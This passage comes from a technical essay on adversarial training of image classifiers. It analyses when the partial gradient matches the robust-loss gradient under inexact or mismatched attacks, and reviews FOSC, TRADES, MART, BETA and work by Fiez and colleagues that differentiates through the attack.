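So far we have assumed that the attack is approaching the global maximum of the loss over S. On a neural network, it may instead be approaching a lower local maximum. As described earlier, Mądry and colleagues handle this case by shrinking S to a region S′ in which that local maximum is the global one.

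We write φ_S′(θ) for the largest loss within S′. If the local maximum is the only maximiser there, a small enough update lowers φ_S′, which is progress against an attack that searches only in S′. But φ_S′ is never larger than the robust loss φ, so the update is only guaranteed to lower a lower bound on φ, and φ itself can go up.

The robust loss rises in the cubic example from the discussion of signed steps, L(θ, δ) = (θ − 1)δ + δ³, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss is 0.5, and the loss has a lower peak at δ = −0.41. Let S′ run from −1 to 0.5, so that the lower peak is its maximum. The partial gradient there is −0.41, so an update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises θ to 0.541. The maximum within S′ falls from 0.136 to 0.120, as the argument implies, but the robust loss rises from 0.5 to 0.541.

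If the global maximiser is unique and the gradient at the local maximum is less than 90 degrees from the gradient at the global one, a small enough step against the first gradient lowers the robust loss φ. Whether the angle is this small in trained networks has to be tested by measuring gradients with respect to θ. It may often be, since both gradients come from altered versions of the same image with the same label, but the argument about S′ doesn't address this.

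The argument also requires very little of the attack, because we can choose an S′ that contains only the perturbation the attack returned. Any perturbation, even random noise, maximises the loss over such a set. We can then conclude only that a training step on a perturbed image lowers the loss on that same perturbed image. If the attack finds a real local maximum, the step also lowers the worst loss in a neighbourhood around it, but we don't know how large that neighbourhood is.

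A search can also end at a point that isn't a maximum. In the one-layer ReLU example of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, an attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there and gives an update of zero. Differentiating through the attack doesn't help, because the response term is also zero.

A random start helps in this case. The loss is also flat at every negative δ, but half of the starts are positive, and from these a long enough attack climbs to δ = 1, where the partial gradient is correct. The average update is then half the true gradient, so it still points in the right direction.

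### Measuring how well the attack has converged

Since the loss alone is a poor guide, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a different measure. They call it the First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC. For a perturbation δ, let g be the input gradient ∂L/∂δ at that point. Then

FOSC(δ) = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ)ᵀg

This is the largest further gain in the loss that S would allow if the loss continued in a straight line from δ. For a box with bound ε it has a simple formula:

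FOSC(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − δᵀg

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. Each colour value contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it could still travel in the uphill direction. The contribution is zero if the gradient is zero or the value is already at the uphill limit. These are the two cases in which the response term vanished at an exact maximiser, so FOSC measures how nearly the attack has satisfied that condition. In the quadratic example at θ = 0.8, it falls from 0.64 after one step to 0.13 after three.

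If the loss is concave in δ, FOSC is an upper bound on the gap between the attained loss and the maximum. Otherwise it indicates only that the search has converged. It is zero at the lower peak of the cubic example and at the useless point δ = 0 in the ReLU example. An attack can therefore have a perfect FOSC and still give an update of zero.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and sorted adversarial test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss. They then trained networks with different PGD step sizes. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks and FOSC values that clustered more closely around zero, but the loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes.

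Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 at a step size of ε/6 hardly changed either FOSC or robustness. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the whole allowed range.

FOSC was also much lower at the 10th pass through the data than at the 60th or the 100th, so PGD converged easily early in training and less well later. Converging well early on does not seem to help the final network. When Wang and colleagues used FGSM for the first 20 passes and PGD afterwards, the final network was more robust than with PGD throughout, and PGD converged better against it late in training.

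They turned this into a training method that stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases to zero. The table compares the method with the network of Mądry and colleagues. The last column is for PGD on a loss that Carlini and Wagner designed for attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner (%) |
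|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

The gain is nearly three points against PGD but only half a point against the other attack. All of these attacks use signed steps, so the response term plays no part and the differences come from the quality of the perturbation. The theory of gradient errors also doesn't easily explain why weak early attacks help. If lowering the robust loss quickly were all that mattered, a more accurate gradient of that loss should be at least as good at every stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may interfere with learning features.

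### Convergence down to a floor

Guarantees for training with inexact attacks mostly have the same form. Suppose that ∇φ changes at a rate of at most ℓ, and that every update uses a gradient g with a learning rate η of at most 1/ℓ. Then

φ(θ − ηg) ≤ φ(θ) − (η/2)‖∇φ(θ)‖² + (η/2)‖g − ∇φ(θ)‖²

The second term on the right is the progress that an exact gradient would guarantee, and the third is the damage that the error can do. Progress is certain while the gradient is larger than the error. Summing over T updates gives

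average of ‖∇φ‖² ≤ 2(φ at the start − minimum of φ)/(ηT) + average of ‖g − ∇φ‖²

The first term disappears as training continues, and the second remains as a floor. By the error estimates above, the floor is proportional to ‖e‖² for the partial gradient and to ‖e‖⁴ for the total gradient, the latter only if the maximiser is in the interior and the attack's derivative converges. The quadratic example reaches the floor exactly when training uses the partial gradient with one attack step. It settles at θ = 0.667, where the true gradient and the error both have magnitude 0.333 and cancel.

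Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for random batches. Let every attack reach a FOSC of at most τ, let μ be the smallest rate at which the loss curves downwards in δ, and let B′ again be the largest rate at which the loss gradient in θ changes with the input. The error of the partial gradient is then at most B′√(τ/μ), and the average squared gradient of the robust loss is at most

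4σ√(ℓΔ/T) + 2B′²τ/μ

where σ² is the variance of the batch gradients and Δ is the excess of the robust loss at the start over its minimum.

The weak point of the proof is its assumption that the loss is μ-strongly concave over the whole of S, which allows only one peak, whereas the restart experiment found many. The guarantee for weakly convex functions, described earlier, doesn't need this assumption, but it requires every attack to come within a fixed amount of the global maximum, which nobody can check for a large network. FOSC is easy to compute, but it doesn't show how close the attack is to the global maximum unless the loss is concave.

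*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), which studies training spread over several machines, also accounts for the inexact attack, carrying its inaccuracy through the updates as an additional error term. It bounds the change in the robust loss's gradient by a multiple of the change in θ plus a term of order ε.

A term of this size is expected. Two perturbations in S can't be further apart than the width of S, so their gradients in θ differ by at most B′ times that width. The same reasoning bounds the error of the partial gradient for any attack, however poor, but the bound is useful only when ε is small. One of the paper's approximation results requires ε to be at most on the order of the learning rate squared.

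Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because its worst perturbation under a limit on each coordinate has an exact formula. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses gradient descent on this robust loss, which is convex, and proves that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin under attack. Because the inner maximum is exact, the analysis has no floor from the attack.

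Applied work often uses the gradient without showing that the theorem's conditions hold. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) trains forecasting models against the worst pattern of missing data. It notes that Danskin's theorem requires the unique optimum, which the search may not find, but uses the gradient anyway because it works in practice.

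*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a bound that behaves quite differently. Here the attacker changes the model's weights by further training, starting from θ. The defender evaluates the gradient at the attacked weights and doesn't differentiate through the attack. Let a be the attacker's learning rate and M the largest rate at which the gradient of the attacker's loss changes. After T steps, the difference between this gradient and the full derivative, relative to the size of the full derivative, is at most

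(1 − aM)^(−T) − 1

With aM = 0.01, the bound is about 11% after 10 steps and 173% after 100, which is too large to be informative. The paper also considers a defender who simulates fewer steps than the real attacker will take. For small a, this adds an error proportional to the number of missing steps. Simulating more steps therefore brings the simulation closer to the real attack, but loosens the bound on what the defender loses by not differentiating through it. In the quadratic example, more steps made the response term smaller because the attack approached a peak of the same loss that training was lowering. The fine-tuning attack optimizes a different loss, so the defender's loss need not be flat where the attack ends.

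## What if the attack maximises a different loss from the one training minimises?

Some methods for ordinary adversarial training, where the attack changes the input, also use one loss to search for the perturbation and another to update the model. Danskin's theorem doesn't automatically apply to these methods, because it is about a single function L that the attack maximises and training minimises.

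Write J(θ, δ) for the function that the attack maximises, and keep L for the training loss. Training now faces a bilevel problem:

minimise over θ: L(θ, δ*(θ)), where δ*(θ) maximises J(θ, δ) over δ in S

The response term is still (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂L/∂δ. When J and L are the same function, this product is zero because L has no slope in any direction in which the maximiser can move. When they differ, a maximiser of J guarantees only that J has no slope in those directions. L may still have one, so the response term can be nonzero even when the attack maximises J exactly, and running the attack for longer doesn't remove it.

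### An attack that aims too far

Take the quadratic loss used earlier,

L(θ, δ) = ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ², with δ between −2 and 2 and θ between 0 and 1

The worst perturbation is δ = θ, and the robust loss has its minimum of 0.25 at θ = 0.5. If the attack instead maximises J = 2θδ − ½δ², the exact maximiser is δ = 2θ, twice the worst perturbation.

The partial gradient is θ − 1 + δ = 3θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 1/3. Since ∂L/∂δ = θ − 2θ = −θ and dδ/dθ = 2, the response term is their product, −2θ. Adding it gives a total gradient of θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 1.

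| Gradient used in training | Final θ | Attained loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training on the total gradient minimises the attained loss, but the robust loss ends at twice its optimal value because the attack overshoots so far that it doesn't raise the loss. For every θ, the loss at δ = 2θ equals the loss at δ = 0, so the attained loss is the loss on the clean input, ½(θ − 1)². Training on the total gradient is therefore the same as training without an attack, and it ends at θ = 1. At that point, the attack returns δ = 2, which gives a loss of 0, although δ = 1 would give 0.5.

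The partial gradient is also wrong, but in the opposite direction. It holds the oversized perturbation fixed, so following it lowers θ further than necessary. In this example, that error is less harmful.

When the attack's loss J is closer to the training loss, the total gradient gives the lower robust loss instead. If J = 1.5θδ − ½δ², the attack returns δ = 1.5θ. Training on the partial gradient then ends at θ = 0.4 with a robust loss of 0.260, and training on the total gradient ends at θ = 0.571 with a robust loss of 0.255. As with an attack that stops early, a small error in δ does less harm when training uses the total gradient. For attacks that return δ = cθ with c above 1, the total gradient ends closer to the robust optimum until c reaches about 1.62. So a mismatch between the two losses doesn't by itself favour either gradient.

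### Nash and Stackelberg

The two end points can also be understood as outcomes of a game between the model and the attack. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Training on the partial gradient searches for such a pair of choices. It stops when δ maximises J and no small change in θ would lower L with δ held fixed. In the example, this happens at θ = 1/3 and δ = 2/3.

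In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other replies after seeing the move, so the first player can plan for the reply. The total gradient accounts for the attack's reply because it includes the change in δ. In the example, the Stackelberg solution is θ = 1, to which the attack replies with δ = 2. This pair is not a Nash equilibrium, because if δ stayed at 2, moving to θ = 0 would reduce the model's loss from 0 to −1.5. But the attack would then reply with δ = 0, and the loss would be 0.5.

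If the attack has a single best reply to every θ, the model's attained loss when it moves first is never higher than at a Nash equilibrium, because the equilibrium θ is always available. That is why the attained loss falls from 0.222 to 0.

When J and L are the same function and the maximiser is unique, the partial gradient is zero exactly where the gradient of the robust loss is zero, so both gradients give the same candidate optima. Even then, a robust optimum need not be a Nash equilibrium, although both satisfy the same first-order condition in θ. For L = 2θδ − ½δ² − ½θ², with δ free to reach 2θ, the robust loss is 1.5θ² and its minimum is at θ = 0. The maximising δ there is 0, and with δ frozen at 0 the loss is −½θ², which decreases as θ moves away from 0 in either direction.

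The order of moves in a Stackelberg game resembles deployment, where an attacker can study a finished model. But a real attacker doesn't have to optimise J. The best first move against the training attack protects the model only to the extent that real attackers choose similar perturbations.

### A test for the two losses

Suppose that at a given θ, every maximiser of J also maximises L. The attack then returns a worst perturbation for L. If L also has a single maximiser there, the partial gradient is the gradient of the robust loss, as before. If every maximiser of J also maximises L throughout a neighbourhood of θ, the response term is zero wherever it exists in that neighbourhood.

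The simplest way to pass is for L to be an increasing function of J. The function may depend on θ, as in L = c(θ) + 6J, because adding a term without δ doesn't move the maximiser.

A two-class classifier is usually trained with the logistic loss, which increases as the margin shrinks, so an attack that minimises the margin also maximises the training loss.

Swapping the two functions can change the result. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero for every margin above 1. If all allowed perturbations leave the margin above 1, they all have zero hinge loss, and an attack on that loss may return any of them. Training on the logistic loss with that attack therefore fails the test, but training on the hinge loss with an attack on the margin passes, because the perturbation with the smallest margin always has the highest hinge loss.

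### A guarantee for two different losses

Mianjy and Arora (2023) deliberately use different losses in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*. They train on the logistic loss, but the attack maximises its reflection about the origin, −log(1 + e^margin). Both functions decrease with the margin, so they have the same maximisers and the pair passes the test.

The reflection changes how quickly the attack converges. When a model is confident and correct, the logistic loss is nearly flat, so a plain gradient step hardly moves the input. The reflected loss is steeper by a factor of e^margin, about 22,000 at a margin of 10. FGSM and signed PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they produce the same perturbations with either loss.

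Their experiments on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST fit this account. For an ordinary network, FGSM caused a 23.6% error rate with both losses. PGD with a limit on each pixel caused a 3.3% error rate with the logistic loss and 28.6% with the reflected one. The PGD algorithm in their paper uses unsigned gradients, which would explain the difference.

They also prove a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which are ReLUs with a small positive slope for negative inputs. Training changes only the hidden layer, and each update holds the attack fixed. The data must be linearly separable, with a margin larger than the longest allowed perturbation. If the attack runs for enough steps, training reaches any chosen level of robust error, where robust error counts only attacks that make the model wrong by more than a certain amount. The number of updates grows with the inverse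 square of the chosen error, and the result holds for a hidden layer of any width.

The proof doesn't rely on Danskin's theorem. It assumes that a linear classifier can separate the data under every allowed perturbation, so each update moves the weights towards a robust separator for any allowed attack, even a weak one. The proof uses the reflected loss only later, to show that PGD would have found a strong attack if one existed. The argument therefore avoids the response term, but only for data that meets the separability assumption.

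### TRADES and MART

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) developed TRADES, the loss behind several of the strongest current models, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its version for several classes is

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) stands for the probabilities the model assigns to the classes. CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities change under the perturbation, and β sets its weight. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *SORA*, β is 6 and the attack takes ten PGD steps to maximise the divergence.

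TRADES passes the test, even though the attack maximises the divergence and training minimises the sum. The other term in the sum, the clean cross-entropy, doesn't contain δ, so the sum is an increasing function of the divergence at every θ. The original paper's two-class version has the same structure, with a loss on the clean input and a maximum over δ in a separate term.

Passing depends on the code. The clean probabilities f(x) inside the divergence also depend on θ, and the theorem permits holding only δ fixed, so the gradient must still flow through f(x). Either order of the divergence's two arguments passes if the attack and the update both use it, but the divergence isn't symmetric, so the two orders can have different maximisers. *SORA* and *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) put the clean probabilities first, while Gowal, Qin and colleagues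 (2020) put them second in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*.

An attack that maximises the divergence also needs a random start. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is zero too, and an attack that starts at the clean image stays there.

MART, a 2020 successor to TRADES, uses what Gowal and colleagues describe as a boosted loss, which treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones. If the attack maximises plain cross-entropy, holding it fixed when differentiating such a loss is justified only where the loss peaks at the same perturbation as cross-entropy. The peaks may differ if the loss also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, or on how far the output has moved from the output on the clean input.

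Gowal and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Under a strong set of attacks, the networks reached 50.8%, 51.9% and 51.9% accuracy respectively, or 58.4%, 59.5% and 58.3% when trained with additional unlabelled images. The researchers also found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking, in which a network's gradients make weak attacks fail even though the network isn't robust. One large MART network scored 71.1% under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under the stronger attacks. We can't tell from this comparison whether a mismatch between attack and loss caused the masking, because MART also changes the training loss.

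### Margin and cross-entropy with several classes

With more than two classes, the margin for a wrong class compares its score with that of the correct class, while cross-entropy depends on all the scores, so the two can rank perturbations differently. In a four-class example from Cevher, where the first class is correct, one perturbation leads to the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and another to (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). The first perturbation fools the model and has a cross-entropy of 0.71. The second doesn't fool the model but has a cross-entropy of 1.35, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the second.

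Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* where maximising cross-entropy misses a successful attack. A linear classifier gives an input (x₁, x₂) the three scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The clean input is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and the perturbation δ can have a length of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at δ = (0, 0.8), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the model is still correct. The margin attack instead returns (0.57, 0.57) or its equally strong mirror image, (−0.57, 0.57). With the first of these, the scores are about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), and the model predicts the third class. Cross-entropy is 0.92 at this successful attack and 0.97 at the unsuccessful one.

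The response term is nonzero if the third score is replaced with a·x₁, where a is a parameter just above 1. This breaks the tie, so the margin attack always returns the perturbation of length 0.8 in the direction (a, 1). Near a = 1, the partial gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a is 0.257. As a grows, the perturbation turns towards the first axis, which contributes a response term of −0.083. The total gradient, which is the derivative of the attained loss, is therefore 0.174. The partial gradient is almost 50% larger than this, even though the attack is exact and the loss is smooth.

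Targeted attacks, which raise the probability of one chosen wrong class, can fail in the same way. With two classes, raising the probability of the wrong class lowers that of the correct one, so the attack also maximises cross-entropy. With three classes, an attack targeting the second class in this example moves the input left, away from the point where cross-entropy is highest.

Maximising the margin instead of the cross-entropy can lower the cross-entropy the attack reaches by only a limited amount. Let M be the largest margin by which any wrong class can beat the correct one, and K the number of classes. The cross-entropy at the margin attack is at least log(1 + e^M), and no allowed perturbation can push it above log(1 + (K − 1)e^M). These bounds differ by at most log(K − 1), which is zero for two classes and about 2.2 for ten. The gap in cross-entropy is small when one wrong class has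 most of the remaining probability, but a small gap doesn't guarantee similar gradients in θ.

### BETA

Robey and colleagues argue that the attack and the update should use different losses. Training aims to reduce classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This step function has no useful gradient, so training minimises cross-entropy instead. That is sound for the model update because cross-entropy (with logarithms to base 2) is never below the classification error, so lowering it limits the error too. The attack, however, tries to increase the error, and raising an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily raise the error itself.

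They therefore let the attack maximise the margin. Their first proposition shows that nothing is lost by this: if the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, its maximiser fools the model, and if it isn't positive, no allowed perturbation makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), works as follows:

1. Start one perturbation for each wrong class, which makes nine for CIFAR-10.
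2. Improve each by gradient steps on the margin for its class, using a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop, and project it back into the allowed set after every step.
3. Return the perturbation with the largest margin.

The training method, BETA-AT, then computes the cross-entropy at this perturbation and takes a gradient step in θ. Its pseudocode doesn't differentiate through the attack, so the update uses the partial gradient. Robey and colleagues state a bilevel problem, whose solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their algorithm omits the derivative through the attack, which is the term that distinguishes solving this problem from searching for a Nash equilibrium.

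This omission is harder to defend here than in the quadratic example. If the margin attack is exact, the attained cross-entropy is an upper bound on the worst-case classification error. Lowering it is then worthwhile even if θ does so partly by changing which perturbation the attack picks, and the total gradient describes how the attained cross-entropy changes with θ. A truncated attack doesn't guarantee this bound, because the attained cross-entropy may be low only because the search failed.

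An appendix describes a smoother variant that keeps the perturbations for all wrong classes and averages their losses, giving more weight to those with larger margins. Because the weights depend on θ, differentiating the averaged loss as written includes the part of the response term that comes from the attack shifting between classes. It omits the rest because each perturbation is held fixed.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They report results for the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and for the final one. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 40-step PGD and under APGD, the PGD variant from AutoAttack. The number after each method's name is the number of attack steps used in training.

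| Training method | Clean, best | PGD, best | PGD, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.6 | 47.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| MART, 10 | 78.8 | 48.4 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT is about as robust as ordinary PGD training and slightly more accurate on clean images. By the end of training it is more robust, because the other methods lose robust accuracy on test images after the learning rate first drops (robust overfitting), while BETA-AT loses very little. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from letting the attack maximise cross-entropy.

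The size of this advantage is uncertain. For the final PGD-trained network, accuracy is three points higher under APGD than under plain PGD, although APGD is meant to be the stronger attack. Between the two checkpoints, ordinary training loses 1.7 points when measured with APGD and 6.5 when measured with PGD. BETA-AT also runs nine searches where PGD runs one, and its authors acknowledge that it takes much more computation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of trying every wrong class.

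The margin is better supported as a tool for testing models. On nine leading networks from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA gave results within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, with the smallest gap being 0.03, and ran about five times faster. A version of APGD that also targets individual classes matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine with the same number of steps.

Mianjy and Arora tried a change that needs less computation on CIFAR-10, in which the attack raises the probability of the likeliest wrong class. They show that this can miss successful attacks. Suppose the three class scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0), and the perturbation has length at most 0.3. The second class is the likeliest wrong answer, but no allowed perturbation lifts its score above the first's. The third class scores 3 at (1, 0.3), where the first scores 2. In training, the change made almost no difference.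 At ε = 8/255 with 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary PGD. They trained for only 20 passes through the data, too few to say much about overfitting late in training.

None of these experiments compares updates with and without the response term, and BETA-AT has no convergence proof. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the method again, leaves a convergence analysis of BETA to future work.

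## What happened when researchers differentiated through the attack?

A few studies have kept the response term in training. They calculated it in three ways, which take different amounts of compute and do not all estimate the same derivative.

### Computing the response term

Unrolling differentiates the attack exactly as it ran. Suppose the attack takes K plain gradient steps of size α, without signs. Each step adds α·∂L/∂δ to the perturbation, so by the chain rule

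dδₖ₊₁/dθ = (I + α ∂²L/∂δ²) dδₖ/dθ + α ∂²L/∂δ∂θ

The recursion starts from dδ₀/dθ = 0, and the second derivatives are those at δₖ. An automatic-differentiation library works through it backwards. It starts with the vector v = ∂L/∂δ at the final perturbation and a running total r = 0. For each attack step, from the last to the first, it then makes two changes:

r ← r + α (∂²L/∂δ∂θ)ᵀ v

v ← v + α (∂²L/∂δ²) v

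If a step clipped some colour values, the library first sets the matching entries of v to zero. At the end, r is the response term.

In the quadratic example, L = ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ², two steps of size 0.5 at θ = 0.8 give δ = 0.6. v starts at 0.2, and r rises to 0.1 and then to 0.15. Adding the partial gradient of 0.40 to r gives 0.55, the total gradient found earlier. According to *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022), the total gradient takes at most twice as much computation as the attained loss. Memory use also grows with the number of attack steps.

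Implicit differentiation ignores the path the attack took and uses only a condition that holds at the maximiser. In the interior of S, ∂L/∂δ is zero at the maximiser for every θ. Differentiating this condition gives the formula that Ablin and colleagues studied,

dδ*/dθ = H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂δ∂θ

where H is the downward curvature −∂²L/∂δ². In a box, the colour values that press against their limits don't move, so their rows of dδ*/dθ are zero and the formula applies to the remaining values. Memory use doesn't depend on the number of attack steps, but every image requires the solution of a linear system.

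ReLU networks cause another difficulty, because the formula breaks down between their kinks. There, the scores are linear in δ and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss never curves downwards and H has no positive curvature. A quadratic penalty on the perturbation, like the one Sinha and colleagues used, fixes this by adding a positive amount to H.

Finite differences require only the attack's output. One changes a single parameter by a small amount s, runs the attack again from the same random start, and divides the change in the perturbation by s. With a different random start, the result would mostly reflect the change of start. Each extra attack gives the response to one parameter, so the full response term needs one extra attack per parameter. Changing all the parameters at once gives the response only along that one direction.

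In the quadratic example, raising θ from 0.80 to 0.81 moves the result of the two-step attack from 0.600 to 0.6075, a rate of 0.75. Unrolling gives the same rate because it differentiates through the two steps that ran. Implicit differentiation gives 1, the rate at which the exact maximiser moves.

Signed steps make finite differences unreliable. On the kinked loss ½θ − |δ − θ| from earlier, the true maximiser moves at a rate of 1 as θ changes. The signed attack's output stays the same for most small changes in θ, which gives an estimated rate of 0, but it jumps from 0.2 to 0.4 between θ = 0.295 and 0.305, which gives an estimate of 20.

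### A guarantee for the attained loss

Fiez and colleagues start from the fact that maximising a non-concave loss exactly is NP-hard in general. They therefore give up on the robust loss and train the model against the algorithm that the attacker runs. In their notation the problem is

minimise over θ: f(θ, 𝒜(θ))

where f is the loss and 𝒜(θ) is the perturbation that the attack returns. This is the attained loss, averaged over the random start if there is one. The attacker may also run several algorithms and keep the strongest result.

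The theorem requires a bounded, smooth loss and a smooth attack, meaning that 𝒜(θ) and its derivative both change at bounded rates as θ changes. The attained loss is then weakly convex, so the earlier Moreau-envelope argument applies. With training on the total gradient, the average squared gradient of the envelope shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. If the attack involves no randomness, a more elaborate method improves the rate to about 1/T^(2/3), where T is now the number of gradient computations.

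This guarantee holds even if there are several maximisers and the attack comes close to none of them. But it covers only the loss that the attack attains. In the cubic example with a smoothed sign function, training on the total gradient converges to θ ≈ 0.77, as the theorem predicts, while the robust optimum is at 0.25.

The constants also depend heavily on the length of the attack. Let M be the largest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes. For K steps of plain gradient ascent, Fiez and colleagues prove that a unit change in θ moves the perturbation by at most

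- (1 + αM)^K in general,
- αMK if the loss is concave in δ,
- M/μ if the loss curves downwards in δ at a rate of at least μ.

With αM = 0.1 and K = 100, the general bound is about 13,800 and the concave one is 10. The number of updates in the theorem grows roughly as the fourth power of the bound, so the guarantee has little practical value for long attacks on non-concave losses.

They argue that real problems rarely behave this badly. To check, they measured the length of the total gradient for attacks of 20 to 100 steps on an MNIST network at four stages of training. The length did not grow exponentially with the number of steps.

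### Why projection falls outside the theorem

The projection step in PGD breaks the smoothness assumption. Fiez and colleagues show this with the loss θδ, where δ lies between 0 and 1. One step of size α from δ = 0, followed by clipping, returns the smaller of αθ and 1. The attained loss is therefore αθ² for θ up to 1/α and θ beyond that.

The slope drops from 2 to 1 at θ = 1/α, so the attained loss isn't even weakly convex there. The boundary example above had the same kind of drop.

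For this reason, Fiez and colleagues removed the projection in their experiments. The theorem still doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because the network contains ReLUs and max-pooling, which violate the assumption that the loss is smooth.

### The MNIST comparison

Fiez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with the total gradient, with the partial gradient, and without any attack. The attack took 10 plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 4. They trained for 100 passes through the data in batches of 50 and repeated the training five times.

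This is close to the fair test that was missing from Goodfellow and colleagues' informal trial in 2014. Under attack, the network trained on the total gradient was more accurate than the one trained on the partial gradient. Fiez and colleagues tested the networks with gradient ascent of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, with several combinations of step count and step size, and with attacks that use the Adam optimiser. They plot accuracy over the course of training, with bands of one standard deviation, but give no table of values.

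Because only the derivative differs, the response term deserves the credit for the gain. Three features of the experiment limit what follows from it.

First, the comparison did not give both methods equal computation. They trained for the same number of passes, but the researchers estimated that using the total gradient doubles the computation per update. With the same amount of computation, the partial gradient method could have used a longer attack.

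Second, the attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. How far it moves an image depends on the length of the input gradient, so a network can weaken the attack by making its input gradients shorter. Shorter gradients wouldn't weaken an attack that uses signed steps.

Third, most of the test attacks have this weakness too. The Adam attacks are more informative, because Adam rescales its steps, so short gradients don't slow it down much. The total gradient also did better against those. But the number of steps times the learning rate was only 0.04 in these tests, so the attacks could move each pixel by only about 0.04. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is far less than the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues allowed on MNIST. The tests also didn't include AutoAttack or any other strong attack with a fixed limit.

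### Would a longer attack have done the same?

For small steps, one can work out what the response term adds. Let g be the input gradient at the clean image, and let the attack take one plain step, so that δ = αg. To first order in α, the attained loss is

L(θ, 0) + α‖g‖²

The total gradient is the derivative of this expression. The partial gradient holds δ fixed at αg, so it differentiates L(θ, 0) + δᵀg only through L and g. The result is the derivative of

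L(θ, 0) + (α/2)‖g‖²

Both updates therefore lower the clean loss plus a penalty on the length of the input gradient, and the response term doubles the weight of the penalty. To this order, the total gradient with a step of α is the same as the partial gradient with a step of 2α. K small steps of size α behave like one step of size Kα, so doubling the number of steps has the same effect as adding the response term. Ablin and colleagues proved the same kind of doubling for least-squares problems.

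The approximation fails when the steps are large enough for the loss to curve along the way, and a learning rate of 4 may well make them that large. Even so, it implies that the MNIST comparison needs a control using the partial gradient with a 20-step attack, which would take about as much computation as the total gradient with 10 steps. Fiez and colleagues used 10 steps for both gradients, so the partial gradient with a stronger attack might have produced the same gain.

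A toy problem in the same paper does vary the number of steps. It comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to imitate data while a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from the real thing. Here each has a single parameter, θ for the generator and ω for the discriminator, and the loss is

f(θ, ω) = −log(1 + e^(−θω)) − log 2

The correct answer is θ = 0. Before each generator update, the discriminator starts from a random ω and takes steps of size 0.01. When it started with ω between −0.1 and 0.1 and took 10 steps, training reached θ = 0 with both gradients, but faster with the total gradient.

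Fiez and colleagues then drew ω from the range −0.5 to 1. With 100 steps, neither gradient reached 0, though the total gradient ended much closer. With 1,000 steps, both reached 0, and the two gradients were nearly the same.

The off-centre start explains the failure. Its average is 0.25, which pushes θ below zero until the discriminator's movement cancels the push. I calculated roughly that, with 100 inner steps, this balance is near θ = −0.6 for the partial gradient and −0.27 for the total gradient. With 1,000 steps, the values are about −0.05 and −0.025. So the response term helped, as the theory of early-stopped attacks predicts, but a longer inner search helped more.

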